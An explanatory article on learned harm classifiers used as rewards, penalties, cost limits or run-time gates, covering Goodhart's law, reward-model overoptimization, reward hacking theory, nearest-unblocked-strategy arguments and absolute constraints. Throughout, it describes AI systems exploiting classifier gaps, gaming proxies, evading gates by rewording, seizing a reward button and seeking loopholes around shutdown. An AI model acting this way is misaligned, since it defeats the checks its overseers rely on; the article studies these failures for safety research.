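# Learned Classifiers as Constraints and as Objectives in AI Safety

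## Using a learned model as a reward, a penalty or a constraint

In AI safety, a learned classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to score how likely something, such as a chatbot's answer or a robot's next movement, is to be harmful. Developers can use this score as an objective, training another AI system to lower it, or as a constraint, letting that system pursue some other goal while barring whatever the classifier marks as harmful. The choice matters because every classifier makes mistakes, and a system strongly optimized for a good score tends to find those mistakes.

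### Reinforcement learning in brief

Most of these systems learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains the terms with a thermostat that should keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, and the actions are turning the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that gives each action a probability in each state. At first the policy is random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many episodes, training shifts the policy toward the actions that brought reward. Training takes only the reward into account, so it does nothing to prevent constant switching that could wear out the heater.

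Language models fit the same scheme. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, treat the prompt as the state and the response as the action. The policy is the language model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible response. Episodes are simpler here, usually consisting of one prompt, one response and one reward.

### Reward models and harm classifiers

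A thermostat's reward can be written in a line of code, but nobody knows how to do the same for "a helpful answer". *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed learning the reward from people's feedback instead, on the assumption that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. The learned model is called a reward model, and another system is trained to maximize its score.

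The usual training data are pairs. A person sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The model gives each response a score, and a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model turns the gap between the scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A gap of zero means even odds, and a gap of 2 means about an 88% chance that the higher-scoring answer is preferred. Training adjusts the model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Because only the gaps matter, adding 100 to every score would change nothing. A reward model of this kind therefore ranks answers but doesn't define a score at which an answer becomes acceptable.

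A harm classifier learns from individual items labelled harmful or harmless. It outputs a probability p that an item is harmful, and training penalizes it by −log p if the item is harmful and by −log(1 − p) if it is harmless, so confident mistakes receive the largest penalties. Lambert describes the same method for models that judge whether a solution to a problem is correct. Both kinds of model are often built as a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a number, and both are measurable proxies for what people care about. How they are built does not determine whether they serve as objectives or constraints.

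### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

The classifier counts an item as forbidden if the item's score is above a threshold. It can err by letting something harmful through (a missed violation) or by flagging something harmless (a false alarm).

*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports detection and false-alarm rates for Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety classifier from Meta. On one curated set, it flagged 85% of violations and 9% of harmless items. When the violations were instructions planted in material that an AI agent reads, it flagged only 54% of them, along with 10% of harmless items. Detection fell because the classifier's training covered this kind of harm poorly, not because anyone had adapted an attack to it. A single accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what kind of violation the classifier was tested on.

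The 9% false positive rate also looks worse when harmful requests are rare. If 10 requests in 1,000 are harmful, the classifier would, at the better of those two sets of rates, catch eight or nine of them and block about 89 harmless requests.

Developers can change the balance between missed harm and false refusals by moving the threshold, without retraining anything. A lower threshold catches more harm but also blocks more harmless material. *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026), which concerns requests that combine text and images, uses a threshold of 0.4 to keep false refusals down, but does not present that value as right for everyone. In that study, most kinds of unsafe request stayed fairly easy to catch over a range of thresholds, while one kind was much harder to separate from safe requests.

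*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested a prompt filter on 970 prompts and found that a threshold of 0.60 separated harmful from harmless prompts most accurately. It cautions that the most accurate threshold may not be the one that lets through the fewest harmful answers at a tolerable rate of refusals. Some classifiers leave little room to adjust the threshold because almost all their scores are at the extremes. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a classifier that reasons in words before giving a verdict, and found that 99.8% of its scores were zero or one. When false alarms were limited to 1% of harmless items, the classifier kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful ones.

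### Goodhart's law

Error rates on a fixed test set measure how a classifier performs when nobody is trying to beat it. Goodhart's law is about what happens once optimization begins. The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing on monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers try to use it for control. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an office-cleaning robot whose bleach use ordinarily tracks how much cleaning it does. If the designer rewards the robot for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain.

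When a language model is trained to maximize a reward model's score, the score typically keeps rising while the quality of the answers peaks and then declines. Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. Here the model does get better at earning the score, even on new prompts, but the score is an imperfect measure of quality.

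Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which a proxy and a goal can come apart.

Regressional Goodhart affects every inexact measure because it requires only noise. If the proxy equals the goal plus a random error, choosing the highest proxy value also favors a large error. The best of a thousand exam results, for example, probably belongs to a good student who also had a lucky day. If the goal and the error are normally distributed with equal variance, an item that scores 10 points above average on the proxy is expected to be only 5 points above average on the goal.

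Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a proxy outside the range in which people observed its relation to the goal. For example, if a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit, its highest readings don't predict damage the way its lower readings do.

In causal Goodhart, acting on the proxy breaks the relation between the proxy and the goal. For example, a builder may use a good model of wind speeds to site windmills, then put up so many that they change the wind.

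Adversarial Goodhart involves other agents with their own goals. In the standard story, which may be a legend, British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

A harm classifier can fail in these four ways. The text with the lowest harm score out of a thousand may be one that the classifier misjudged. Long training can push a chatbot toward kinds of text that the labelled examples didn't include. Removing rude words may lower the score without removing the harmful content. A user can also reword a forbidden request until it passes.

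In Manheim and Garrabrant's basic model, a threshold is enough to produce the regressional and extremal Goodhart effects, even though nothing maximizes the proxy. A regulator picks a cut-off and permits every state whose proxy value reaches it. Any advantage that constraints have must therefore come from how much optimization pressure acts on the classifier's errors, and from what applies that pressure.

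### One classifier in four roles

Suppose developers have a chatbot, a reward model that scores how helpful its answers are, and a harm classifier that scores each answer between 0 and 1. They can use the classifier in four ways.

Developers can train the chatbot to minimize the harm score by using the negative of that score as its reward. Any reduction in the score then increases the reward, whether from 0.9 to 0.1 or from 0.02 to 0.01. Training samples answers and makes the low-scoring ones more likely, whether they are harmless or are harmful answers that the classifier misjudged. Leike and colleagues reproduce a similar result from Atari games, in which an agent trained to maximize reward from a frozen reward model earned more and more of it while its actual game score plummeted. An empty answer would also earn a high reward if the reward depended only on harm, so in practice developers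 need to add a second term for helpfulness.

A weighted penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the helpfulness reward whenever the classifier flags an answer, much as a designer might give a cleaning robot a negative reward for knocking over a vase. With a penalty of 5, a flagged answer that gains 6 points of helpfulness still adds 1 point to the reward. The trained policy again searches for high reward, and it can now get it either by evading the classifier or by accepting the penalty when the gain in helpfulness is larger. Leike and colleagues argue that blocking an action can work better than a large negative reward because larger rewards later could make up for the loss.

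*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues that the weight on a penalty sets how much harm can be traded for a given gain, but doesn't specify how much harm will result. A language model that was supposed to give no unsafe answers may end up giving a few in return for a modest gain in helpfulness. Finding a suitable weight also takes trial and error. In the paper's example, which concerns a neural network's size rather than its safety, reaching the required level took seven training runs. Sometimes no weight works. The paper illustrates this with the problem of minimizing cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x no higher than a limit between 0 and 1. The solution lies exactly at the limit. If the limit is replaced with a penalty on sin x, any weight below 1 sends x to π/2, which breaks the limit, and any weight above 1 sends x to 0, which meets the limit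 but gives the worst possible value of cos x.

A cost limit states the level directly: maximize helpfulness, provided that the average harm score stays under a set figure. The formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (2022) defines it as ordinary reinforcement learning with two additions, a cost for each step and a limit d. The policy must earn as much reward as it can while

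expected total cost ≤ d

*CRAX* (2026), a set of test environments for simulated agents, uses simple costs, such as 1 for hitting an obstacle or 1 for exceeding a speed limit. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) gives the everyday example of a heating system that minimizes energy use subject to a requirement of thermal comfort, which is easier to specify than a single reward that weighs comfort against energy use. To enforce a limit on average cost, training commonly penalizes cost with a weight called a Lagrange multiplier, which rises while the average is above the limit and falls while it is below.

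Training under a cost limit still optimizes the policy against the classifier, although the policy gains nothing extra by scoring far below the limit. The limit applies to the cost the classifier assigns, so a violation it misses may add no cost. The limit also applies to the average cost. If the cost is 1 for a flagged answer and 0 otherwise, a limit of 0.01 permits one flagged answer in a hundred, however bad that answer is.

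Finally, the developers can leave training unchanged and use the classifier as a gate that blocks or replaces flagged answers at run time. In Anthropic's system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a detector that uses little compute scores each exchange and passes any above its threshold to a second classifier for a closer check. The system refused 0.05% of queries in production traffic. A chatbot whose training never involved the gate has had no chance to learn the gate's errors, but an outside user can still search for them by trying one wording after another.

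A sampler can also pick out a filter's errors. This program draws many answers to the same prompt, discards those that the filter flags and returns the one with the highest helpfulness score. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, use the term safety hacking for cases where the selected answer passes the filter but is unsafe. The sampler selects only for the helpfulness score, so it returns an unsafe answer that the filter missed if that answer scores highest.

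A classifier's role can stay the same while the process searching for its errors changes. Suppose the developers later retrain the chatbot with the gate switched on, so that blocked answers receive no reward. The classifier and its threshold do not change, but the policy can now learn what the classifier misses. Labels such as "constraint" and "gate" are therefore not enough to predict how a system will fail.

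They also make raw comparisons misleading. A reward model that breaks down during long training and a gate that survives a month of public use may differ in accuracy and in the optimization pressure on them, as well as in role. A fair comparison would hold accuracy fixed and increase the pressure, measured for instance by the number of candidates the sampler draws or by how far training has moved the policy from its starting point. It would also need a measure of harm other than the classifier itself. It could then test which role fails later, and less badly, as the pressure grows.

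## Arguments for and against forbidding instead of rewarding

People who argue for constraints often merge two claims. One is that it is easier to describe what a system must not do than to describe everything people value. The other is that a system searches less for the same mistakes in a description when it is used as a constraint than when it is used as an objective. Either claim could be true without the other. An almost complete list of forbidden acts may still fail, because a capable system searches for the few acts the list omits. A crude classifier may work for years if nothing searches for its errors.

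### Blocking an action or penalizing it

Leike and colleagues defend side-constraints, such as blocks on particular actions, on the grounds that some outcomes are too bad to allow even once. An AI assistant that handles someone's email, for instance, must never write certain messages. A penalty may not be enough, since later rewards can outweigh it, especially if the reward has a loophole. Suppose that breaking a rule loses the agent 1,000 points once but opens up a loophole worth 10 points per step. After 101 steps, the agent is ahead. A bigger penalty can't reliably prevent this, because nobody knows in advance how much reward the agent could get from undiscovered loopholes. An agent with a mistaken model of the world may even break the rule for a gain that never comes. A block prevents the action regardless of how much the agent would gain or expects to gain.

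Making the penalty enormous also makes false alarms more harmful. If the penalty is a million points and the classifier has a 1-in-10,000 chance of wrongly flagging a harmless action, the agent loses an average of 100 points to false alarms each time it acts, and it may learn to do nothing. When the classifier is used as a gate instead, a false alarm only blocks the flagged action.

The argument works for violations that the classifier catches. A violation it misses is neither penalized nor blocked, so neither design prevents it. Leike and colleagues see the main drawback as the burden on the people who supply the labels. These people have to understand early which actions can lead to unacceptable outcomes, because the agent must learn about disasters without causing any. For complicated tasks, they may need help from other AI agents. The burden is heavier when it is harder to describe what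 to forbid.

### Describing only what is forbidden

David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes as davidad, gave the claim about description a precise form. In December 2022 davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, outlined a plan to build a model of the world that people can understand, state safety requirements in terms of that model, and prove mathematically that an AI system's policy meets them. The plan depends on what he called the deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" means having to do with duties and prohibitions). According to the hypothesis, people can find a set of understandable measurements on any predicted course of events, each equal to zero when nothing is wrong and negative otherwise, that meets two conditions:

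1. If all the measurements stay near zero, humanity very probably survives.
2. Keeping them near zero is feasible with technology within reach.

Without the second condition the hypothesis would be trivial, since a ban on all activity by AI systems might satisfy the first.

The hypothesis is more modest than a theory of human values. Let V stand for all the principles that people would endorse on full reflection, and K for "don't kill everyone". V implies K, but it also contains a great deal that has nothing to do with survival. The hypothesis needs only some property Q in between:

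V ⇒ Q ⇒ K

Dalrymple uses hearing as an analogy. Keeping sound below 80 decibels protects people's ears, and nobody needs to understand music to set that limit. Dalrymple also points to laws, which draw increasingly formal lines around definitely bad things and seem to have done much to reduce them. *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, which summarizes a later version of the plan, proposes to first specify the absence of a catastrophe, and perhaps a few limited tasks such as supplying clean water. That would leave more time for the harder problem of specifying value.

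His main candidate for Q is respect for boundaries, such as the one between a person's body and everything outside it. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* quotes him as expecting such a rule to cover deaths from violence and pandemics but probably not deaths from cancer, which develops inside the boundary. The same post argues that no finite set of prohibitions would ensure survival. A surgeon is right to cross a patient's boundary, and an AI system could cause everyone's death without crossing any. It could take over the whole economy, wait until people had forgotten how to run it, and then stop maintaining it.

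A reader of the post answered both cases by saying that the patient consents, and that a system that withdraws promised support is taking something that belongs to others. These answers are reasonable, but the rule would then have to include definitions of valid consent and implied promises, and both are hard to state exactly. The post also mentions killing Hitler in 1940, which led the reader to wonder whether the rule should be to minimize the total number of boundary violations. Minimizing a total is an objective, so this would give up the constraint.

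D’Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that an AI system could follow a standard morality of duties and prohibitions without being especially safe, and that safety should come first where the two conflict. This is a stronger objection to relying on ordinary moral rules to keep people safe than to the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, whose prohibitions are chosen for their effect on survival.

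Cheng (2026) argues in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* that no finite set of rules or comparisons can capture which of two language model answers is better, because that depends on who is asking, what they already know and many other things that affect one another. But Cheng sees errors as discrete and says each can be checked for separately, since an answer either contradicts itself or doesn't, for example. Each new prohibition shrinks the set of permitted answers and never allows one that an earlier prohibition ruled out, so with enough prohibitions almost any remaining answer should be acceptable.

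The set of permitted answers can keep shrinking forever and still contain a terrible one, if each new prohibition removes only a harmless answer. Harm also isn't always discrete. Whether a chemistry answer is dangerous can depend on its level of detail and on what came earlier in the conversation, which is one reason classifiers need thresholds.

Cheng's evidence comes largely from methods that use negative judgments as the training signal, and so as an objective rather than a constraint. One of these methods matched standard reinforcement learning on mathematics problems by penalizing wrong solutions without rewarding correct ones. Their success suggests that people can learn a lot from collecting examples of what is wrong, but it is little evidence of how a constraint holds up under pressure. Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may be hard to describe through prohibitions,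 and would leave those to preference learning.

davidad's hypothesis does not settle the question of adversarial pressure either. A commenter on davidad's post observes that any search for a policy that satisfies the formal statement is "putting adversarial pressure" on that statement. A mathematical proof would help because it would rule out missed violations relative to the model and the stated requirements, but a learned classifier comes with no such proof.

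Dalrymple has since become more hopeful about describing what people value. In *dialogue is there a natural abstraction of good*, a 2026 conversation with Gabriel Alfour, he says that recent language models have acquired a general concept of what it means to be good, which makes alignment "much much easier than I had thought". Alfour replies that neither people nor models have found such a concept and that models regularly try to deceive their users. Dalrymple agrees about the deception. If he is right about the concept, there is less reason to settle for describing only catastrophe, and classifiers built from those models should improve both as constraints and as objectives.

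### Absolute constraints as a failsafe

Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, starts from a different place, with the question of what people should conclude when an AI system plans something monstrous. Suppose it plans to kill millions of innocent people. Either this is what people would want on reflection, or something has gone wrong with the system. The second is far more probable. To put illustrative numbers on it, say there is one chance in a million that such an act is truly desirable and one in a thousand that a flaw leads the system to plan it. Given that it does plan it, the probability of a flaw is

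0.001 / (0.001 + 0.000001) ≈ 99.9%

A ban on the act therefore improves the system's behavior in nearly every case where the ban changes it. The ban should be absolute, because a system with badly mistaken goals may assign the act a value large enough to outweigh any penalty.

Absolute constraints could also help when the system's calculations are correct. Barrington imagines beings that turn resources into wellbeing far more efficiently than humans do. A system that maximizes wellbeing would have reason to replace humanity with them. Its designers could train it to believe falsely that humans are worth more, but the system might find evidence that the belief is false, or the belief might distort its other conclusions. A system with an absolute constraint against replacing humanity could judge the replacement more valuable and still not carry it out.

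The failsafe argument supports bans on a small number of extreme acts, but it weakens as the forbidden acts become more ordinary. When a harm classifier flags a question about medication, the chance that the answer would be harmless is far higher than one in a million, so a ban will often make things worse.

Barrington also requires the ban to be well articulated, since a system forbidden to kill might instead make people so miserable that they kill themselves. The same requirement applies to a duty not to interfere with a shutdown button, where Barrington expects that a system "will be motivated to find loopholes". The argument explains why a good description should be binding, but it doesn't show that making a description binding protects it from attack.

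One of Barrington's proposed designs has two separately trained parts, a maximizer that proposes actions and a vetoer that refuses those with unacceptable risks. Barrington expects the maximizer to learn which proposals the vetoer refuses and to stop making them. But if the vetoer is a learned classifier, the maximizer can also learn which harmful proposals get through, as a chatbot can when it is retrained with its gate switched on.

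### Why an absolute constraint needs a limit on risk

Almost every action, including driving to the supermarket, has some chance of killing someone. A constraint that forbids any risk of death would forbid nearly everything, and one that forbids only actions that are certain to kill would permit Russian roulette. An absolute constraint therefore needs a limit on risk, which for a learned classifier means a threshold on its score.

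Suppose the limit is a 0.1% chance of a death per action, and a delivery robot's typical trip carries a 0.05% chance. Every trip passes. If the risks are independent, the probability of at least one death in 1,000 trips is

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^1000 ≈ 39%

After 10,000 trips it is above 99%. The robot has obeyed the constraint every time.

A plain probability threshold treats a small risk of killing one person the same as an equal risk of killing a thousand. Barrington's rule avoids this weakness by multiplying probability by severity and then rounding the result. If each death counts as 1 and the rule rounds to the nearest 0.01, a 0.05% chance of one death comes to 0.0005, which rounds to zero. The same chance of a thousand deaths comes to 0.5, which doesn't. The system finds the actions with the lowest rounded figure and chooses the one with the most ordinary value. Ordinary value also counts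 deaths, so the system still prefers the safer of two otherwise equal actions.

Rounding alone doesn't solve the problem of repeated risks, as Barrington acknowledges. Someone could divide an act that is certain to kill into a thousand acts that each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing, and each risk might round to zero. Barrington suggests making the rounding finer as the system's total risk grows, which amounts to a risk budget. To keep the total risk over 1,000 trips below 1%, each trip could carry a risk of about 0.001%, a fiftieth of what the robot's trips actually carry.

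A budget of that kind is hard to enforce with a classifier. To be 95% confident that the actions it passes cause a death less than once in 100,000 times, developers would need to observe about 300,000 of them without a death. The classifier would also have to distinguish a 0.001% risk from a 0.05% risk. Many classifiers can't, and the reasoning-based classifier's scores can't show the difference because almost all of them were zero or one.

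Limits on risk can also make behavior depend on ignorance. Barrington describes Ronnie, who is pointing a revolver at Amber with one of its 100 chambers loaded. If the loaded chamber is next, firing would kill Amber but prevent many other deaths. Otherwise it would only frighten her. Ronnie has a duty not to kill but none to save lives, and a 1% risk of killing counts as acceptable. If he knew the loaded chamber was next, he would have to hold fire, and if he knew it wasn't, he would have no reason to shoot. But he doesn't know, so he should shoot, because the risk is treated as zero and many lives may depend on it.

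This violates the sure-thing principle, a standard principle of rational choice. Under that principle, if you should do the same thing whatever the answer to a question is, you should do it even if you don't know the answer. Barrington considers the result acceptable for an agent with duties. It is awkward in practice, though, because Ronnie does better by his own standards if he doesn't look in the chamber, and a system with a limit on known risk may likewise have reason not to find out how dangerous its plan is.

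### The nearest unblocked strategy

The main argument against constraints is that a system forbidden from carrying out one plan may turn to a similar plan that is still allowed. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the collaborative website Arbital, describes a hypothetical AI system whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and takes out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. When the programmers add a penalty for that, it turns to cocaine. When they extend the penalty to all known drugs, it tries to invent a new one. They then forbid it to administer any drugs, so it plans to pay people to do so, and later to advertise heroin. After one more patch, it goes back to taking out the garbage, and the problem seems solved. Later, when it has become too capable for anyone to correct, it finds a way to make human brains produce their own opiates.

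The story uses penalties, but the same reasoning applies to strict prohibitions. Whatever made the forbidden plan score highly probably makes similar plans score highly too, so the highest-scoring remaining plan is likely to be just outside the prohibition and bad for the same reasons. Good behavior after a patch is weak evidence that the patch is complete, because the system may not have found the next bad plan yet.

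Arbital gives three preconditions for the problem:

1. The system chooses actions for their consequences, or searches in some other way that can lead from a blocked option to a similar one that meets the same criterion.
2. The domain is too rich for people to be sure they have described all the relevant neighbors of the blocked option. In tic-tac-toe one can check every square, so the problem doesn't arise.
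3. People can't give the system an exact test of what is valuable in that domain. Chess is also too rich to describe move by move, but a chess program has an exact test for a win, so its programmers don't need an endless series of patches.

A learned classifier does not change the first precondition, because how hard a system searches depends on its training and on how it selects among possible outputs. A classifier helps most with the second. The world still offers as many options as before, but nobody has to list every drug similar to heroin, because a classifier trained on several drugs may recognize a new one. It would remove the third only if it identified harm as reliably as the rules of chess identify checkmate.

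Arbital's article gives a reason to doubt that labelled examples can achieve this. The set of poisonous molecules has a very complicated shape, even though a single word describes it, and any collection of examples is likely to leave parts of that shape undetermined. Llama-Guard-3-8B has such gaps even when nobody is searching for them, since it missed far more violations of one kind than of others. In a narrow domain with plentiful examples, the gaps may be small enough not to matter.

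Something similar happens when governments outlaw a profitable practice and businesses move to the nearest legal one. It also happened in a naval wargame in the early 1980s. Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, designed fleets in which damaged warships instantly traded places with ships in the rear. The organizers changed the rules to slow the exchange. Lenat reported that the changes created more loopholes than they closed, including one in which a damaged ship sank itself to keep the fleet agile. An agent playing the video game Road Runner also found a new forbidden strategy.

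The researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Arbital's article, agreed with its reasoning but doubted that it would matter much. He thought sensible developers wouldn't build advanced systems to maximize a goal minus a list of exceptions, because that approach "looks totally doomed". Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that the alternative designs Christiano favored would probably also turn out to maximize something over a rich set of options. They disagree about the first precondition, which may hold for some systems and not others. Training a model for weeks against a fixed score involves a great deal of search, while drawing a single answer from a chatbot involves little.

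Even when all three preconditions hold, the argument shows only that a constraint can fail. The same classifier might fail sooner as an objective, because training would then directly reward low harm scores, including those that result from gaps in the classifier.

### Learning the point of a prohibition

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, has proposed that a system treat patches as examples to generalize from. For example, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its owner forbids it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue vase and a red one, and the owner forbids those colors too. Armstrong suggests having the robot infer from these prohibitions that it shouldn't break any vases. The robot has to make some inferences anyway, because even "don't break white vases" has to apply in every room and every kind of light. A learned classifier is one way to implement this proposal.

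The vase example is favorable because the intended rule, "don't break vases", is the simplest one that fits, simpler than a rule with a list of colors. In other cases the simplest rule is the wrong one. If people deliver reward by pressing a button, "reward comes from the button" is a simpler explanation of the evidence than any account of what the people approve of, and a system that learns it has a reason to seize the button. Armstrong hoped that a system could generalize from a varied set of patches to quite different prohibitions, such as one on imprisoning small children, but he left open whether it might learn to manipulate people instead.

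Arbital's own remedy is to reverse the default and list what the system may do. Its *Conservative concept boundary* explains the idea with numbers. Suppose someone says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and that 4, 14 and 28 don't. "Odd numbers" fits, but it also admits −1 and 9^999, which are very unlike the examples. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" fits too and admits far less. A conservative learner selects a rule that is simple and admits as little as possible.

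One example is a system that has to make a burrito that is safe to eat. With a list of what is forbidden, people have to think of every poison, because a system that has seen burritos with botulinum toxin labelled as bad may still use ricin. If people instead show the system several permitted burritos, none of which contains poison, it stays close to those examples. It would also buy ingredients and cook them instead of assembling a burrito from molecules, because that is how people usually make burritos. If no ordinary method works, it can flag the unusual step and ask people about it.

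A permitted list is meant to refuse by default anything unlike the approved examples. Readers of Arbital's article asked whether this was just a classifier trained with a heavy penalty for accepting bad items. Yudkowsky answered that the training examples may be ambiguous in ways nobody has noticed. Raising the penalty makes a classifier stricter about items like those in its training data, but it doesn't determine how it treats something entirely new.

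Permitted lists cause more false alarms. A warehouse robot can do its job with a short list of approved movements, but a chatbot restricted to answers much like approved ones would refuse many of the unusual questions it is useful for. Arbital also acknowledges that even a narrow category of permitted options may contain a few dangerous ones, and that a system may find them under enough optimization pressure.

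## How hard each use pushes on the learned model's errors

A system is under pressure to exploit a learned model's errors when it benefits from changing the model's score. If the score is the objective, every improvement in it is a benefit, so the pressure lasts as long as training does. If the score is a constraint, the benefit depends on how close the system is to the limit and how much reward the forbidden behavior would bring.

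### Reward and distance from the starting policy

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far developers can optimize against a reward model before the answers get worse. Human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They treated its "gold" scores as the truth and used them to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, optimized a language model against each proxy, and tracked the gold score.

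They measured optimization pressure by the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting policy. This is the average, over the trained policy's answers, of the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one. If every answer is now ten times as likely as before, the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3. For best-of-N sampling, which draws N candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, it is log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 5.9 for a thousand candidates. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold score followed two formulas:

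best-of-N: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the initial rate of gain and β sets how fast the gain turns into a loss. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-N curve peaks at d = 2.5 and returns to zero at d = 5. Reaching the peak takes about 1,400 candidates, but returning to zero would take about 200 billion. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, because the divergence keeps growing as training continues.

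Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it also predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization. Proxies with fewer than about 2,000 training comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

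Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, as optimization moves the answers away from those in the proxy's training data. Regressional Goodhart alone would not explain the decline, because a higher proxy score still means a higher gold score on average if the gold scores and the noise are independent and normally distributed. The GPT-3 series models in the study were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn that the formulas may not hold for models that can.

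*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended these curves to methods that learn from preference pairs without training a separate reward model. It found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, so leaving out the reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. In their simplified model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about the rest. Even the best of N such draws is typically only about σ√(2 log N) above average. If every compared answer is relevant to the prompt, the true gain at divergence K is therefore at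 most

σ √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2M))

With 600 comparisons, the ceiling is about 3.8σ, however large K becomes. With 300,000 comparisons, 500 times as many, it is about 5.2σ, an increase of just over a third. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, gains grew about this slowly. For the smallest proxy, the logarithm of M fit almost as well as the square root of that logarithm, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. Developers who train a system to maximize a learned score can't expect twice as much data to double the amount of optimization they can safely apply.

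### Which proxies are safe to maximize

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives an exact definition of a proxy that can be optimized without ever lowering the true reward. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite order, and unhackable otherwise.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the robot's only choice is which rooms to clean, a proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable. It scores some choices equally when the owner would prefer one, but it never ranks a worse choice above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner.

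The unhackable proxy stops being safe once the robot is allowed to choose at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, while another cleans all three rooms 45% of the time and nothing otherwise. The proxy gives the first policy 1 point and the second 0.9, but their true values are 1 and 1.35.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. If policies may assign any probabilities to their actions, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same value. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so each reward function points in a direction in the space of those frequencies. If two reward functions point in different directions, some small change in behavior raises one and lowers the other. Restricting the policies to those with nearly the best proxy score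 doesn't help, because small changes in every direction are still possible. If the set of policies is finite, however, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

The theorem shows that a harmful change exists, but not that training will find it. It also counts harmless disagreements between the proxy and the true reward. For example, a dishwashing robot might in principle earn little proxy reward and much true reward by solving climate change, but nobody needs to worry that training will find that policy.

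A classifier can work as a constraint even when it ranks the permitted answers wrongly, as long as every answer that passes is acceptable. Suppose it always overestimates harm, and gives scores of 0.08 and 0.06 to two answers whose true harm is 0.01 and 0.05. A system that minimizes the score picks the second answer, which is more harmful. If the system instead only requires a score below 0.1, both answers pass, and the true harm of both is below that limit.

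Real classifiers also underestimate harm, and the theorem still applies to the reward that the system maximizes within the limit. Skalse and colleagues list constrained reinforcement learning among the alternatives to maximizing a reward. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object in *Correlated Proxies* that it "simply shifts the difficulty" from designing a reward to specifying constraints. But the overestimating classifier shows that specifying a constraint can be easier, because a constraint tolerates some errors that an objective does not.

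### Stopping before the decline

If optimizing a proxy helps at first and does harm later, developers could stop training before the harm begins. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) studied when to stop. They paired true rewards with proxies in small simulated environments, including grids and random networks of states, and increased the optimization pressure step by step. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward fell once the pressure passed some point.

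The explanation is geometric, and a walker in a room illustrates it. The walker should go north but follows a compass that points 60 degrees too far east. At first, each step still brings the walker a little farther north. Then the walker reaches a wall that runs from northwest to southeast. The compass points partly along the wall toward the southeast, so the walker slides that way and moves back south. In reinforcement learning, the room is the set of action frequencies that some policy can achieve, and the walls are the limits of that set. Stronger optimization pushes the policy against more walls, and each one can turn it away from the true goal.

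The stopping rule requires an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its greatest possible rate. For θ = 60°, the threshold is 87% of that rate. The walker progresses at the full rate in the open room but at only 26% of it along the diagonal wall, so the rule stops the walker there.

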